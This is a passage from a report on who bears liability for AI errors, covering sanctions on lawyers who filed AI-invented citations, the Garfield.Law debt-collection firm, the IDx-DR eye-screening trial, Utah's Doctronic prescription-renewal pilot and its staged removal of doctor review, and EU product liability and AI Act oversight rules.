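| *People v. Crabill*, Colorado, 2023 | Noticed it, kept quiet and falsely blamed an intern | Suspension for a year and a day, 90 days of it served |
| *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, Oregon, 2025–26 | Deleted the fake cases but kept the statements of law | $110,204 in all |
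| *Fletcher v. Experian*, Fifth Circuit, 2026 | Was less than forthcoming | $2,500 |
| *Lnu v. Blanche*, Ninth Circuit, 2026 | Filed a correction that did not disclose AI use | $2,500 each and six months' suspension from that court |
| Abhishek Kumar, English tribunal, 2026 | Admitted using AI in a reply that AI had drafted, with more false material | Struck off |

Kumar's case is unusual because he was defending himself before the Solicitors Disciplinary Tribunal, which was already considering his conviction for employing someone with no right to work. The tribunal would have struck him off for either offence alone. He was a registered foreign lawyer, not a solicitor, and argued that *Ayinde* did not directly apply to him. The tribunal answered that he had to meet the standards of his profession like anyone else it regulates.

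In all six cases the lawyers made things worse after the original mistake. The Fifth Circuit wrote that it would probably have imposed a lighter penalty if the lawyer in *Fletcher* had been more open, and the Ninth Circuit made a similar point in *Lnu*. Penalising concealment more heavily than the error gives lawyers a reason to own up before a judge relies on the false citation.

Some sanctions also affect clients. A New York federal judge ended a case over a lawyer's false citations and ordered him to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered them (Law360, *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*). In a Massachusetts insurance dispute, a federal judge barred the plaintiffs' lawyer from representing them and ordered him to pay up to $10,000 in costs (Law360, *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*). In June 2026 a judge removed the lawyers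 on both sides of a case after finding that both had used AI (Amir, 2026, *Judge kicks lawyers off cases are finding out both were using AI*). Clients whose lawyers are removed have to find new ones and pay them to learn the case.

### The client's claim, and the developer's position

Fines and costs orders do not compensate the lawyer's own client, who has to sue separately for negligence and prove a loss. Pinsent Masons' former clients got essentially the order they wanted and the firm paid their extra costs, so they would have little to sue for.

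A client whose case ended because of false citations could have a large claim, but its value depends on the country. Suppose the lost case had a 40% chance of success and was worth £200,000 in England or $200,000 in the United States. An English court would typically award the value of the lost chance, which is £80,000. An American court usually requires the client to show that the case would probably have succeeded, so the client would get nothing. With a 60% chance, the English award would be £120,000 and the American one the full $200,000.

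A lawyer would find it difficult to recover any of this money from the AI's developer. In the Pinsent Masons chat records, the answers Lawyer A received repeatedly included instructions to check the official text. Lawyers also have a duty to check because these tools are known to make things up, so a developer could argue that the lawyer's failure to check caused the loss.

In March 2026 the insurer Nippon Life Insurance Company of America sued OpenAI in a federal court in Illinois. It alleges that ChatGPT helped a woman who had settled her disability claim against the company try to reopen it with baseless filings, one of which cited an invented case, and that this amounted to practising law without a licence. OpenAI said the complaint had no merit. The woman was representing herself by then, so even a win for Nippon would not establish that a lawyer who signed a false filing could recover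 the resulting costs from the developer.

### Garfield.Law: a narrower job for the software

In May 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) authorised Garfield.Law, the first firm in England and Wales to provide its legal services through AI. It helps small businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000 through the small claims court. The firm's system cannot propose case law, which the SRA considered a high-risk area for language models, and it takes no step without the client's approval.

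Philip Young, the solicitor who co-founded the firm, said at the launch that he would check every output at first and move to sampling later. Full review is hard to sustain at these prices. A £10 check by a solicitor would cost five times as much as the reminder letter. On a £500 debt, it would pay for itself only if the letter had more than a 2% chance of losing the client the whole sum. Sampling is easier to defend here than in a court filing on a disputed point of law, because the letters are similar and the size of the debt limits most possible losses.

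Garfield.Law has the same legal responsibility as any other law firm. Named solicitors are accountable for what the system produces, and the firm must carry professional indemnity insurance. The SRA's standard minimum for a firm set up as a company is £3 million per claim, which is 300 times the largest debt Garfield.Law handles.

Pinsent Masons also had insurance and responsible solicitors. Its error concerned legislation, so a ban on case law would not have prevented it. But a firm that only collects small debts relies on the same few rules in every case, so its solicitors can check the wording of those rules before the software uses them. Lawyer A, by contrast, was asking about a point on which even an insolvency judge was unsure.

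## Eye screening and prescription renewal without a clinician's signature

In a few areas of American medicine, an AI system's output can take effect without a clinician reviewing it, whereas a lawyer who signs a court filing is responsible for every citation in it, even if software found them all. Since 2018, an AI system called IDx-DR has been able to screen people with diabetes for eye disease without a specialist reading the photographs. In January 2026, Utah launched a pilot that is meant to let a chatbot renew prescriptions without a clinician's review. IDx-DR had to meet performance thresholds set in advance, but Utah's agreement with the chatbot's maker doesn't set any.

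### An eye test without an eye specialist

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. Treatment for this damage, called diabetic retinopathy, works best if doctors find it early, but fewer than half of Americans with diabetes have their eyes examined as often as guidelines recommend. With IDx-DR, patients can have the test at their family doctor's office. An ordinary staff member with four hours' training takes four photographs of the patient's eyes and uploads them. Either the patient has more than mild retinopathy and should see an eye-care professional, or the test is negative and the patient should repeat it in 12 months (American Academy of Ophthalmology, 2018).

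In *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) tested the system on 900 people with diabetes at ten primary-care sites. Expert photographers took a second, wider set of pictures, and a specialist reading centre in Wisconsin graded them to establish who had the disease. Abràmoff founded the company behind IDx-DR, so it helps that an outside centre supplied the correct answers. These are the results for the 819 people with complete data:

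| | More than mild retinopathy | Mild or none |
|---|---|---|
| Software refers the patient | 173 | 65 |
| Software advises a repeat test in 12 months | 25 | 556 |

After statistical adjustment, the software detected the disease in 87.2% of people who had it (sensitivity) and correctly ruled it out in 90.7% of those who didn't (specificity). Both figures exceeded the pass marks of 85% and 82.5%, which the researchers had discussed with the FDA. But the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity runs from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true figure could be below 85%. The software would have failed under the rule used in the clinical-audit study, which required the lower limit of the interval to reach the target.

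The software missed one case in eight, but most of those were milder cases, which can still be caught at the next test. It caught 37 of the 38 people whose photographs showed sight-threatening disease, including all 16 with the most advanced form. The alternatives catch fewer cases. Abràmoff and colleagues cite earlier studies in which ophthalmologists who examined the eye directly caught 33%, 34% and 73% of cases by the same standard, and a patient who skips the examination cannot be diagnosed.

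The trial included extra patients at higher risk, but among the 500 analysed participants recruited in the ordinary way, 97 (19.4%) had the disease. If 1,000 such people had readable photographs, IDx-DR would refer about 244, 75 of them unnecessarily, and tell the other 756 to come back in a year. About 25 of those 756 would have the disease. In routing terms, coverage is about 76% and the error rate among accepted cases is 3.3%. The unnecessary referrals do little harm because a specialist examines each patient before any treatment.

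If the photographs are too poor to read, the software prompts the operator to retake them and, if that fails, to widen the patient's pupils with drops. It still gave no result for 33 of the 852 people whom the reading centre had graded. Ten of the 33 had the disease, a higher share than in the rest of the trial, so a clinic should send such patients to a specialist.

A negative result also covers only one disease. The software cleared 6 of the 11 people with an enlarged optic cup, which can be a sign of glaucoma. A patient who takes "negative" to mean healthy eyes and skips a full examination could be worse off for having had the test.

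The FDA authorised IDx-DR in April 2018, and Abràmoff and colleagues call it the first autonomous diagnostic AI authorised in any field of medicine. Twenty years earlier, the FDA had let AutoPap release up to a quarter of cervical slides unread, but IDx-DR gives a result to every patient with readable photographs. Its maker, Digital Diagnostics, now calls it LumineticsCore, and the company's *LumineticsCore® (formerly known as IDx-DR) Pivotal Trial* presents the same 2018 study. Retinal Physician's *FDA clears AI device for portable diabetic retinopathy screening* describes a competing autonomous system from AEYE Health that works with a handheld camera. In AEYE Health's studies, the system's sensitivity was 92% to 93%, and more than 99% of patients got a result.

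IDx-DR's maker accepts liability for wrong results when a clinic uses the system as intended. A family doctor who isn't trained to read retinal photographs can't check the software's answer, so making that doctor pay would prevent few errors. The company can reduce missed cases or include their cost in its price. The American Medical Association now wants developers to take more responsibility for other tools.

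### What Doctronic may renew

Renewing a prescription takes more judgement about the patient than reading a photograph does, because the dose may need changing or a new drug may react badly with the old one. Doctronic, a medical chatbot company, argued in its application to Utah that most renewals are routine, and that doctors often grant them after going through a standard set of questions or without any contact with the patient.

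A 2024 law allows Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy to suspend particular rules temporarily so that a company can test an AI product. The office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) is still labelled a draft, but the office, the state's licensing division and the company signed it on 23 and 24 October 2025. It allows Doctronic's software to renew prescriptions for 192 drugs, for 30, 60 or 90 days at a time. These range from vitamin E and melatonin to antidepressants, blood thinners and flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats. The software may not renew controlled substances, start a new drug or change a dose.

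A renewal goes through five steps:

1. The patient proves their identity through an outside verification service.
2. The patient uploads a photograph of the old label or pill bottle, and the software matches the name and reads the drug and dose.
3. The software searches Surescripts, a network that holds prescription records, for a more recent prescription.
4. The chatbot asks about the condition, how well the drug is working, side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent laboratory tests.
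5. The software applies clinical guidelines and either approves the renewal or passes the case to a doctor licensed in Utah.

The software must defer to a doctor if it finds a newer prescription with a different dose, the patient's information conflicts, the case falls outside the guidelines, or the symptoms suggest that the drug is doing harm. It must also defer when a case's complexity exceeds "predetermined safety thresholds", but the agreement gives no values for them. Patients and pharmacists can ask for a doctor at any point, and each renewal must include a notice to the pharmacist that it came from an AI.

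If the software can't confirm the patient's identity or read the label, the patient gets an email address for technical support, and no doctor takes over. That prevents fraud, but a patient about to run out of blood-pressure tablets still needs a refill.

The software gets much of its clinical information from the patient. The right dose of apixaban, a blood thinner on the list, can depend on kidney function. A patient whose kidney function has declined may feel fine and answer every question honestly, and the software may then approve a dose that is too high. A doctor with the patient's laboratory results could notice the decline. In May 2026 the state considered whether to require access to existing health records in the pilot. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) weighs the advantages of such access against the information that American prescribers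 routinely have when they renew a drug. That comparison is fair for the average renewal but matters less for a drug like apixaban, where one missing test result can be dangerous.

### Removing the doctors in stages

The agreement reduces human review in three phases:

| Phase | Patients | What doctors review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 250 | Every decision, before the pharmacy receives the prescription |
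| 2 | The next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards |
| 3 | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month |

Some press reports describe a stricter first phase than the signed agreement does. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reports that doctors review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medication, and Medical Economics (2026) presents this as Doctronic's own requirement. The agreement requires review for 250 patients in all, and *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (*JAMA Health Forum*, 2026) gives the same number. Doctronic may choose to do more than the agreement requires.

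The agreement sorts the 192 drugs into nine classes, so reviewing 250 renewals in each class, as the press described, would take 2,250 reviews instead of 250. By the 3/n rule, 250 reviews without an error would show only that the overall error rate was below about 1.2%. They would show much less about the riskiest drugs. Only five of the 192 are in the class that prevents blood clots. If patients asked for every drug equally often, six or seven of the first 250 would want one of those five, and seven renewals without an error are compatible with an error rate of up to 35%. Reviewing 250 renewals per class is the better design, and the state could still adopt it because the agreement lets the office impose further safeguards.

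Phase two would lower the upper limit on the error rate to about 0.24% if all 1,250 patients in the first two phases got through without an error. Reviewing renewals afterwards can also prevent some harm, since a doctor who spots a bad renewal the next day can call the patient before they have taken many tablets. But the agreement sets no deadline for these reviews. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will check only 10% of cases in phase two, which would breach the agreement unless the state has approved a change in writing.

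In phase three, rare errors could go unnoticed for months. If the software renews 1,000 prescriptions a month and two are dangerous, doctors who review a random 5% to 10% will find a dangerous one every five to ten months on average. By then the software will have issued 10 to 20 dangerous renewals. Complaints from patients and pharmacists might reveal the problem sooner.

The biggest gap is the lack of a written standard for passing. Schedule B, the safety protocol attached to the agreement, lists what Doctronic must measure, including the share of requests the AI approves, how often doctors agree with it, and how often patients and pharmacists ask for a doctor, but it sets no threshold for any of these measures. The state has promised that phase two will begin only after the software shows "consistent safety" in phase one. But officials could define that after seeing the results, whereas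 IDx-DR's developers had to set their pass marks beforehand.

IDx-DR's developers also locked their software before the trial. Schedule B instead provides for regular updates, and Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals. Such a change would add approvals in cases that were too doubtful for the old version to approve. Reviews of the old version would include few such approvals, so doctors should check a new set of approvals before the updated version renews prescriptions without their review.

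### Still in phase one

In July 2026 the company expected to move to fully automated renewals soon, according to the Associated Press report *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026). Seven months after the launch, the pilot was still in phase one, and doctors were approving every renewal.

The agreement could expire before phase three begins. It lasts 12 months from its signing in October 2025, and the state can extend it only once, for up to 12 more months. If 100 new patients a month used the service, phase two would take ten months to reach its 1,000 patients, so it would have to start by December 2026 to finish before a full extension ends in October 2027.

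### How often doctors agreed with the software

The state published results for the first five months in May 2026. The software recommended renewal for 72% of requests and passed the other 28% to a doctor. Two agreement rates have circulated for the renewals it recommended, 91% and 97%, and both are correct. The first doctor to review a recommendation agreed with it 91% of the time and otherwise asked for more information. A second doctor then looked at the disputed cases. In 97% of all the recommended renewals, one doctor or the other found the renewal appropriate. For every 100 requests, the figures work out roughly as follows:

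| The software's decision | The doctors' view | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | The first doctor agrees | 66 |
| Renew | The first wants more information, the second would renew | 4 |
| Renew | Neither would renew on the information collected | 2 |
| Pass to a doctor | The doctor agrees that this was right | 19 |
| Pass to a doctor | The doctor finds it overly cautious | 9 |

The 97% agreement rate is biased in the software's favor because the second doctor saw only the cases in which the first had disagreed with it. The second review could therefore only raise the rate. If a second doctor had also checked the approved renewals and questioned 9% of them, as the first did, both doctors would have approved only about 83% of all renewals. The first doctor's 91% agreement rate is more useful, since one doctor decides in ordinary practice.

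Neither figure measures accuracy the way the eye trial did. The doctors work with Doctronic, knew what the software had recommended, and judged each case on the information it had collected. If the chatbot failed to ask about a symptom, the reviewer might never learn of it. Automation bias could also have raised the agreement rate, since clinicians in the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues made worse decisions after seeing a wrong prediction. The state has started an independent review, which would be more informative if the outside doctors questioned some of the patients themselves before seeing the software's decision.

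The 72% may also leave out people who gave up, failed the identity check or wanted a drug that isn't on the list. If so, the software could save Utah's doctors less work than that figure suggests.

Doctronic's application had cited a much higher figure: in a study of 500 urgent-care consultations, the software's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases. Its leading diagnosis matched in only 81%, and both of Doctronic's founders took part in the study. Urgent care deals mostly with new complaints, so the study was never strong evidence about renewals, and the pilot's 91% has now replaced the 99.2% figure.

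It is harder to tell how much harm the disputed renewals would have done. In an update about three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents. Doctronic rated none of the disputed cases above "minor-to-moderate" risk. That is encouraging, but a doctor had to authorise every prescription, so the lack of incidents is evidence about the software and the doctors together. Outside testers who tried to trick the system found weaknesses, but the state judged that the safeguards make harm to ordinary users unlikely.

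### When it would make sense to stop reviewing

The pilot's numbers allow a rough version of the break-even calculation. Suppose each review takes two minutes of a doctor's time, which costs $5. Reviewing 100 recommended renewals then costs $500 and finds about three that neither doctor would approve, or about $167 for each one found. Review is therefore worth its cost if an unjustified renewal does more than $167 of harm on average.

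The average harm from an unjustified renewal is almost certainly small for vitamin E or an allergy tablet, but it could easily be large for a blood thinner, because a single serious bleed can cost tens of thousands of dollars in hospital care alone. If one unjustified renewal in 100 led to a $50,000 bleed, the average harm would be $500 per unjustified renewal. Ending routine review early for the safest drugs and keeping it for the riskiest would make sense, but the agreement moves all 192 drugs through the same three phases at the same time.

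Doctronic has its own financial reason to end review, because it charges $4 per renewal, less than a doctor's review would cost in this example. According to Medical Economics, the company says the fee covers identity checks and retrieving medical records, although Schedule B promised that users would pay nothing for identity checks.

### The medical board's objections

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called on the state to suspend the pilot immediately, in a letter dated 20 April and signed by 11 of its 14 members. They complained that they had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. They also argued that each renewal requires a fresh review of the dose, side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works, so it is not an administrative task. A patient who keeps renewing without that review could stay on an outdated treatment for years.

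State officials refused the next day. In its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the Utah Department of Commerce argued that the pilot was already safe because a doctor reviewed every decision. It added that medical professionals had examined the plan before launch, that Doctronic reports monthly, and that the state can cancel the pilot at any time. It also reminded the board that its role is advisory and that it should have agreed on its letter in a public meeting. Perrone reports that the five people overseeing the programme are AI specialists and none is a doctor.

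The state's answer holds for phase one, but the board was mainly worried about what comes later. Doctors' earlier checks of every renewal won't protect patients once the software works alone. The board should have a say in when that happens, and the agreement already requires Doctronic to share its benchmark results with the state medical board. Since the exchange, the two sides have set up a joint working group.

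The board's argument also has a gap, because it compared the software with a doctor who reassesses the patient at every renewal, and many doctors don't. If a busy clinic renews a prescription after a glance at the chart, software that asks eight sets of questions might be safer. To find out, the state could take renewals by Doctronic and by ordinary clinics, remove anything that shows who decided, and have outside doctors grade both. The pilot has no such comparison group. In its spring update, the state acknowledged that it did not yet have robust evidence of benefits, because it had scheduled most of those measurements for the later phases. It had heard anecdotes about patients who liked getting help at night or in their own language.

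Utah has since expanded the programme. *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that the state approved three more pilots in October, covering prescription renewals, acne and physical therapy after childbirth. These could eventually provide care plans and medication without human review. *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) adds that outside evaluators will take part. Another renewal pilot, described on the Utah Department of Commerce's website, uses nearly the same stages as Doctronic's: 250 requests reviewed before completion, 1,000 reviewed afterwards, then monthly samples. It screens for suicidal thoughts and signs of mania, which are rarer and more dangerous than most side effects of a blood-pressure tablet. The number of reviews should depend on how rare and how serious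 the potential errors are, so there is no good reason for both pilots to use 250.

### Who pays for a wrong renewal

The agreement suspends professional discipline but does not affect patients' right to sue. Utah's licensing division promises not to act against Doctronic for practising without a licence, as long as the company keeps to the terms. In the later phases, the AI will make the decision but a Doctronic doctor will still be listed as the prescriber, according to Drug Topics (2026). The division also promises not to discipline that doctor for relying on the software, provided the doctor has no direct contact with the patient or another provider.

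In the Pinsent Masons case, the judge publicly admonished supervisors who had approved a letter without looking up the rule it quoted. In Utah's pilot, a doctor's name could appear on hundreds of prescriptions the doctor never saw, with no risk to their licence. Disciplining doctors for not checking would be unfair, because the pilot's purpose is to remove that check. But a pharmacist who sees a doctor's name may assume the doctor has considered the case, so the label identifying the renewal as AI-generated is very important.

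A patient who is harmed can still sue Doctronic. The agreement states twice that it doesn't remove any legal remedy against the company, and Drug Topics reports that Doctronic has acknowledged that it and its doctors are liable. Doctronic has also bought malpractice insurance that holds the AI to the same standard as a doctor, according to Becker's Hospital Review. This arrangement is sensible because the company controls the software and decides how carefully to test it, and an insurer that expects claims has a reason to ask about error rates.

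The protection has two gaps, though. The agreement requires Doctronic to have adequate financial resources but doesn't require insurance or set a minimum amount of cover. Garfield.Law must carry at least £3 million of cover per claim, even though it only pursues small debts. Doctronic's terms of service also limit claims against it, and the agreement wouldn't override a limit that a court found valid, because it preserves only remedies that are "legally available". Utah could close both gaps by requiring a minimum level of insurance as a condition of the pilot and barring the company from limiting claims over renewals.

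The state has protected itself better, because Doctronic must cover any losses that the AI office and the licensing division suffer from the pilot. Taxpayers shouldn't have to pay for a private company's mistakes, but as long as Doctronic can pay, the officials who decide when doctors stop reviewing renewals have little money at stake.

Evidence would be less of a problem than in many medical cases because Doctronic has promised to log every decision the software makes. However, the agreement exempts the AI from a Utah rule that requires telehealth providers to keep medical records and make them available to patients. Privacy laws still apply and may give patients another way to get the information, but some might have to sue to find out why the software approved their prescription.

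A patient would still have to win a negligence claim before the malpractice insurance paid them anything. Suppose the patient on apixaban whose kidneys have declined has a serious bleed after the software renews the old dose. If a court holds the AI to a doctor's standard, the patient has to show that a reasonably competent doctor would have asked for a recent kidney test before renewing. Doctronic could call witnesses to say that many doctors renew apixaban without one. If the court accepted that as reasonable practice, the patient would lose the claim.

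## European Union product liability: when the software maker must pay

From 9 December 2026, patients in the European Union who are injured by faulty software should be able to claim compensation from its maker without proving that anyone was careless. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985 and counts software as a product. In Utah, the apixaban patient could lose a negligence claim because many doctors renew the drug without a kidney test. A European patient in the same position would instead have to show that the software was unsafe. Clients who lose only money cannot claim under the new rules.

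### Which software, which countries and from when

The directive covers software whether the customer installs it on a device or uses it through the cloud. The developer of an AI system counts as its manufacturer, and a company that sells somebody else's software under its own name does too. A hospital that builds a tool for its own use can also count as the manufacturer. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the patient can also claim against the importer. Free and open-source software is exempt if nobody supplies it commercially, but a company that builds it into a commercial product is liable for its defects.

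The new rules apply only to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed this date from 9 December. Older software stays under the 1985 rules, which left it unclear whether software was a product. However, an update or the software's own continued learning can make old software a new product under the law. Unless safety rules set a different test, this happens only if the maker's original risk assessment did not foresee the change and the change creates or increases a danger.

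Each country has to write the directive into its own law, and many are late. With less than four months left before the deadline, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found that only Hungary, Lithuania and Croatia had finished. Twelve countries had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known progress. The German parliament passed its law in October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026) reports that the Austrian government had still not put a bill before parliament on 4 December. If a country misses the deadline, a patient there generally can't use the directive against a private company and has to rely on the old national law or seek compensation from the state for the delay.

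### When a wrong output is a defect

Under strict liability, the maker pays for a wrong answer only if the patient proves that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider the product's instructions, its foreseeable uses and any ability to keep learning after its release.

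It is unclear how this test applies to software that works as intended but is sometimes wrong. IDx-DR, the eye-screening system, misses about one case in eight, and American regulators knew its error rate when they authorised it. A European court might decide that the public can't expect better from such a screening tool, and a patient whose disease it missed would then lose the case. But courts must also take account of any failure by a product whose purpose is to prevent damage, such as a smoke alarm, and a screening tool is arguably similar. The patient's case is much easier if the software falls short of its advertised accuracy or has an obvious bug.

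Makers can release a better version without conceding that the old one was defective. But for especially risky products, such as life-sustaining devices, a court can treat an item as defective because it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective. Copies of the same version of a program are identical, so proof of a bug in one copy could support claims by many patients.

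A maker might also argue that its software only supplied information, which isn't a product under the directive. In 2021, in *VI v Krone-Verlag*, the EU's Court of Justice rejected a claim under the old rules against a newspaper that had published advice to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes. A wrong dose on a screen looks similar. No court has settled the point, but the argument should fail, because the new directive recognises that software can cause damage through its execution, and this software calculates the dose.

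### The same fault in a hospital and a tax office

Suppose two programs share a fault that moves a decimal point one place to the right. One, used in a hospital, turns a dose of 1.5 milligrams into 15, and the overdose costs the patient €40,000 in treatment and lost wages. The other, used by a tax adviser, turns a deductible expense of €25,000 into €250,000, and the tax authority fines the client €40,000 for underpaying.

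The patient can recover the €40,000 from the software's maker. The taxpayer can't, because the directive covers only certain kinds of loss:

| Loss | Does the maker have to pay? |
|---|---|
| Medical bills and lost wages after an injury | Yes |
| Medically recognised psychological harm | Yes |
| Pain and suffering | If national law allows it |
| Damage to property, unless its use is purely professional | Yes, but not for the defective product itself |
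| Loss of private data | Yes, if it costs money to restore |
| Loss of data used for work | No |
| A tax penalty or other purely financial loss | No |
| A privacy breach or discrimination alone | No |

The old rules also left victims to bear the first €500 of any property damage, and Januschewsky notes that this deduction disappears.

The taxpayer would probably also fail the test for a defect, which concerns safety rather than fitness for use. Tax software that miscalculates may be worthless, but it doesn't endanger anyone. If the client were a company, it couldn't claim, because only natural persons can. The same limits exclude most losses that AI errors cause in law, billing and consulting, such as a lost lawsuit or an overpaid invoice. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) gives the example of JPMorgan, which leaves its customers to bear the losses its AI agent causes.

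The taxpayer can still sue under national contract or negligence law. The obvious defendant is the tax adviser, who had a contract with the client and should have noticed a tenfold error. The adviser can then try to recover the money from the software supplier, subject to any liability cap in their contract. Suing the maker directly is harder, because the taxpayer usually has no contract with it and some countries restrict negligence claims for purely financial losses. German law, for example, generally doesn't let people recover such losses from someone who was merely careless and had no contract with them.

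This difference affects how much each maker has reason to spend on preventing errors. If each program handles 100,000 cases a year and the fault causes a €40,000 loss in one case in 10,000, the maker of the medical software owes €400,000 a year, or €4 per case. It would save money by removing the fault for anything less than that. The maker of the tax software owes nothing under the directive, so only its customers and contracts give it a financial reason to fix the fault.

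### How the patient proves it

Patients can't see inside the software, so once a patient has presented enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the directive requires the court to order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, such as test results and error logs. The court must keep the order proportionate and can protect trade secrets, but it can also require the maker to present the evidence in an easily understandable form. The subscribers who sued LinkedIn in California had to find a specific deficiency before they could ask for the review's error rates, but a European patient should get such figures much sooner.

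The court must presume that the software was defective in any of three situations:

- The maker doesn't disclose the evidence it has to disclose.
- The software broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm.
- An obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use.

A tenfold overdose probably counts as an obvious malfunction. A defect is harder to prove when software misses a tumour, because even good software misses some. In such cases, a further presumption applies if proof remains excessively difficult after disclosure, for instance because the technology is complex. The patient then has to show only that a defect is likely, or that it is a likely cause of the injury. The patient can show that proof is difficult without explaining how the AI works. The maker can rebut any of these presumptions with evidence of its own.

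Countries may apply this rule differently. Reed Smith reports that draft laws in Finland and Sweden set a lower threshold than "excessive difficulties", which may conflict with the directive's ban on stricter or looser national rules.

The maker can also avoid liability by showing that it never put the product on the market, or that the defect resulted from obeying a legal requirement. It can argue that the defect arose after the sale, unless the defect came from a software update under its control or from its failure to supply an update needed for safety.

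The maker can also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. The standard is the most advanced knowledge available, regardless of what the maker knew. This defence is unlikely to work for invented facts, or for accuracy that falls when the software is used on different patients, because researchers have documented both problems for years. Finland will continue to disallow this defence.

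A patient has three years to sue from when they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and who was responsible. The right to compensation normally ends ten years after the product reached the market, or 25 years if the injury was slow to appear.

### When a human reviewer misses the error

Suppose a hospital pharmacist approved the 15-milligram dose without checking it. Under Article 13 of the directive, the maker must still pay the patient in full, because a third party's act or omission does not reduce its liability. The maker can then ask the hospital for a contribution if national law allows it. Only the fault of the patient, or of someone for whom the patient is responsible, can reduce the claim. The directive's preamble gives the example of a person who carelessly fails to install an update.

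The table assumes that the court divides responsibility by percentage:

| Who else was at fault | The maker owes the patient | The maker may recover from the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | €40,000 | Nothing |
| The pharmacist, 30% | €40,000 | €12,000 |
| The patient, 25%, for ignoring a call to stop the tablets | €30,000 | Nothing |

A maker therefore can't reduce its liability to the patient by pointing out that a qualified person should have caught the mistake. It can still cite the human review to argue that the software wasn't defective. If it sold the software as an aid and told hospitals to check every output, it will say that nobody was entitled to expect the software to be safe without that check.

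That argument has limits because a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe, and foreseeable use includes mistakes people make when their concentration lapses. The experiment by Jabbour and colleagues showed that clinicians make worse decisions after seeing wrong predictions, so a maker will find it hard to call automation bias unforeseeable.

The patient can also sue the hospital for negligence over the pharmacist's failure. A contract can't limit what the maker owes the patient, but the maker and the hospital can agree on who ultimately bears the cost. Makers will probably ask hospitals for indemnities, and hospitals that sign them will have a stronger reason to check the software's output.

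### Human oversight under the AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, places its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems, including requirements for human review. Article 14 requires the provider, usually the developer, to design such a system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. Article 26 requires the deployer, such as a hospital, to assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months.

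Article 14 names automation bias and requires the provider to enable reviewers to remain aware that they may rely too much on the system. Awareness is a weak remedy. In the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, the model's wrong predictions cut clinicians' accuracy from 62% to 50%, even though the clinicians had all the information they needed to overrule it. The Act doesn't set a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch, or require them to form their own view before they see the software's answer, so a hospital could probably comply even if its reviewers missed many of the software's errors.

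These duties don't apply yet. In July 2026 the EU postponed them, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives late technical standards and slow national preparation as reasons. The new dates come from European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), which its publisher updated in October 2026:

| High-risk system | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment and credit assessment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
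| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

By October only one of the European standards for high-risk systems had appeared, and it concerned quality management.

The amendments reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) leave the wording of Articles 14 and 26 unchanged, but they let the European Commission limit Article 14 for some products if the safety laws covering those products protect people equally well. They also weaken a separate duty to train staff. Organisations must now support their staff's understanding of AI, but don't have to guarantee any particular level of it.

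The delay makes some patients' claims harder. Breaking a mandatory safety rule creates a presumption of defect, but a patient can't rely on Article 14 for a medical device until August 2028. Existing device rules may serve instead. The minimum period for keeping logs is also short, so a patient who learns of a missed tumour two years after the scan may find that the logs no longer exist, unless another law required the hospital to keep them. The taxpayer can't rely on these articles even after 2027, because the Act doesn't list a private adviser's tax software as high-risk.

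### The AI Liability Directive that the EU dropped

In 2022 the Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that the defendant's fault had caused the AI's output. Unlike the product liability rules, it could have covered purely financial losses where national law did. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law, according to Stanciuc (2026), *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*.

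The proposal would probably have done little for the taxpayer. Its disclosure rule covered only high-risk systems, and it was not meant for cases where AI only advised a person who then made the decision, as the tax adviser did. It would have been more useful to a client whose software filed the return by itself.

When the European Parliament debated the issue again in October 2026, Socialist and Green members called for a new liability law, while Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, said the AI Act already gave the EU a full rulebook. Her answer does not address the main complaint, because the AI Act lets authorities fine companies but gives victims no right to compensation.

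### Software as a product in the United States

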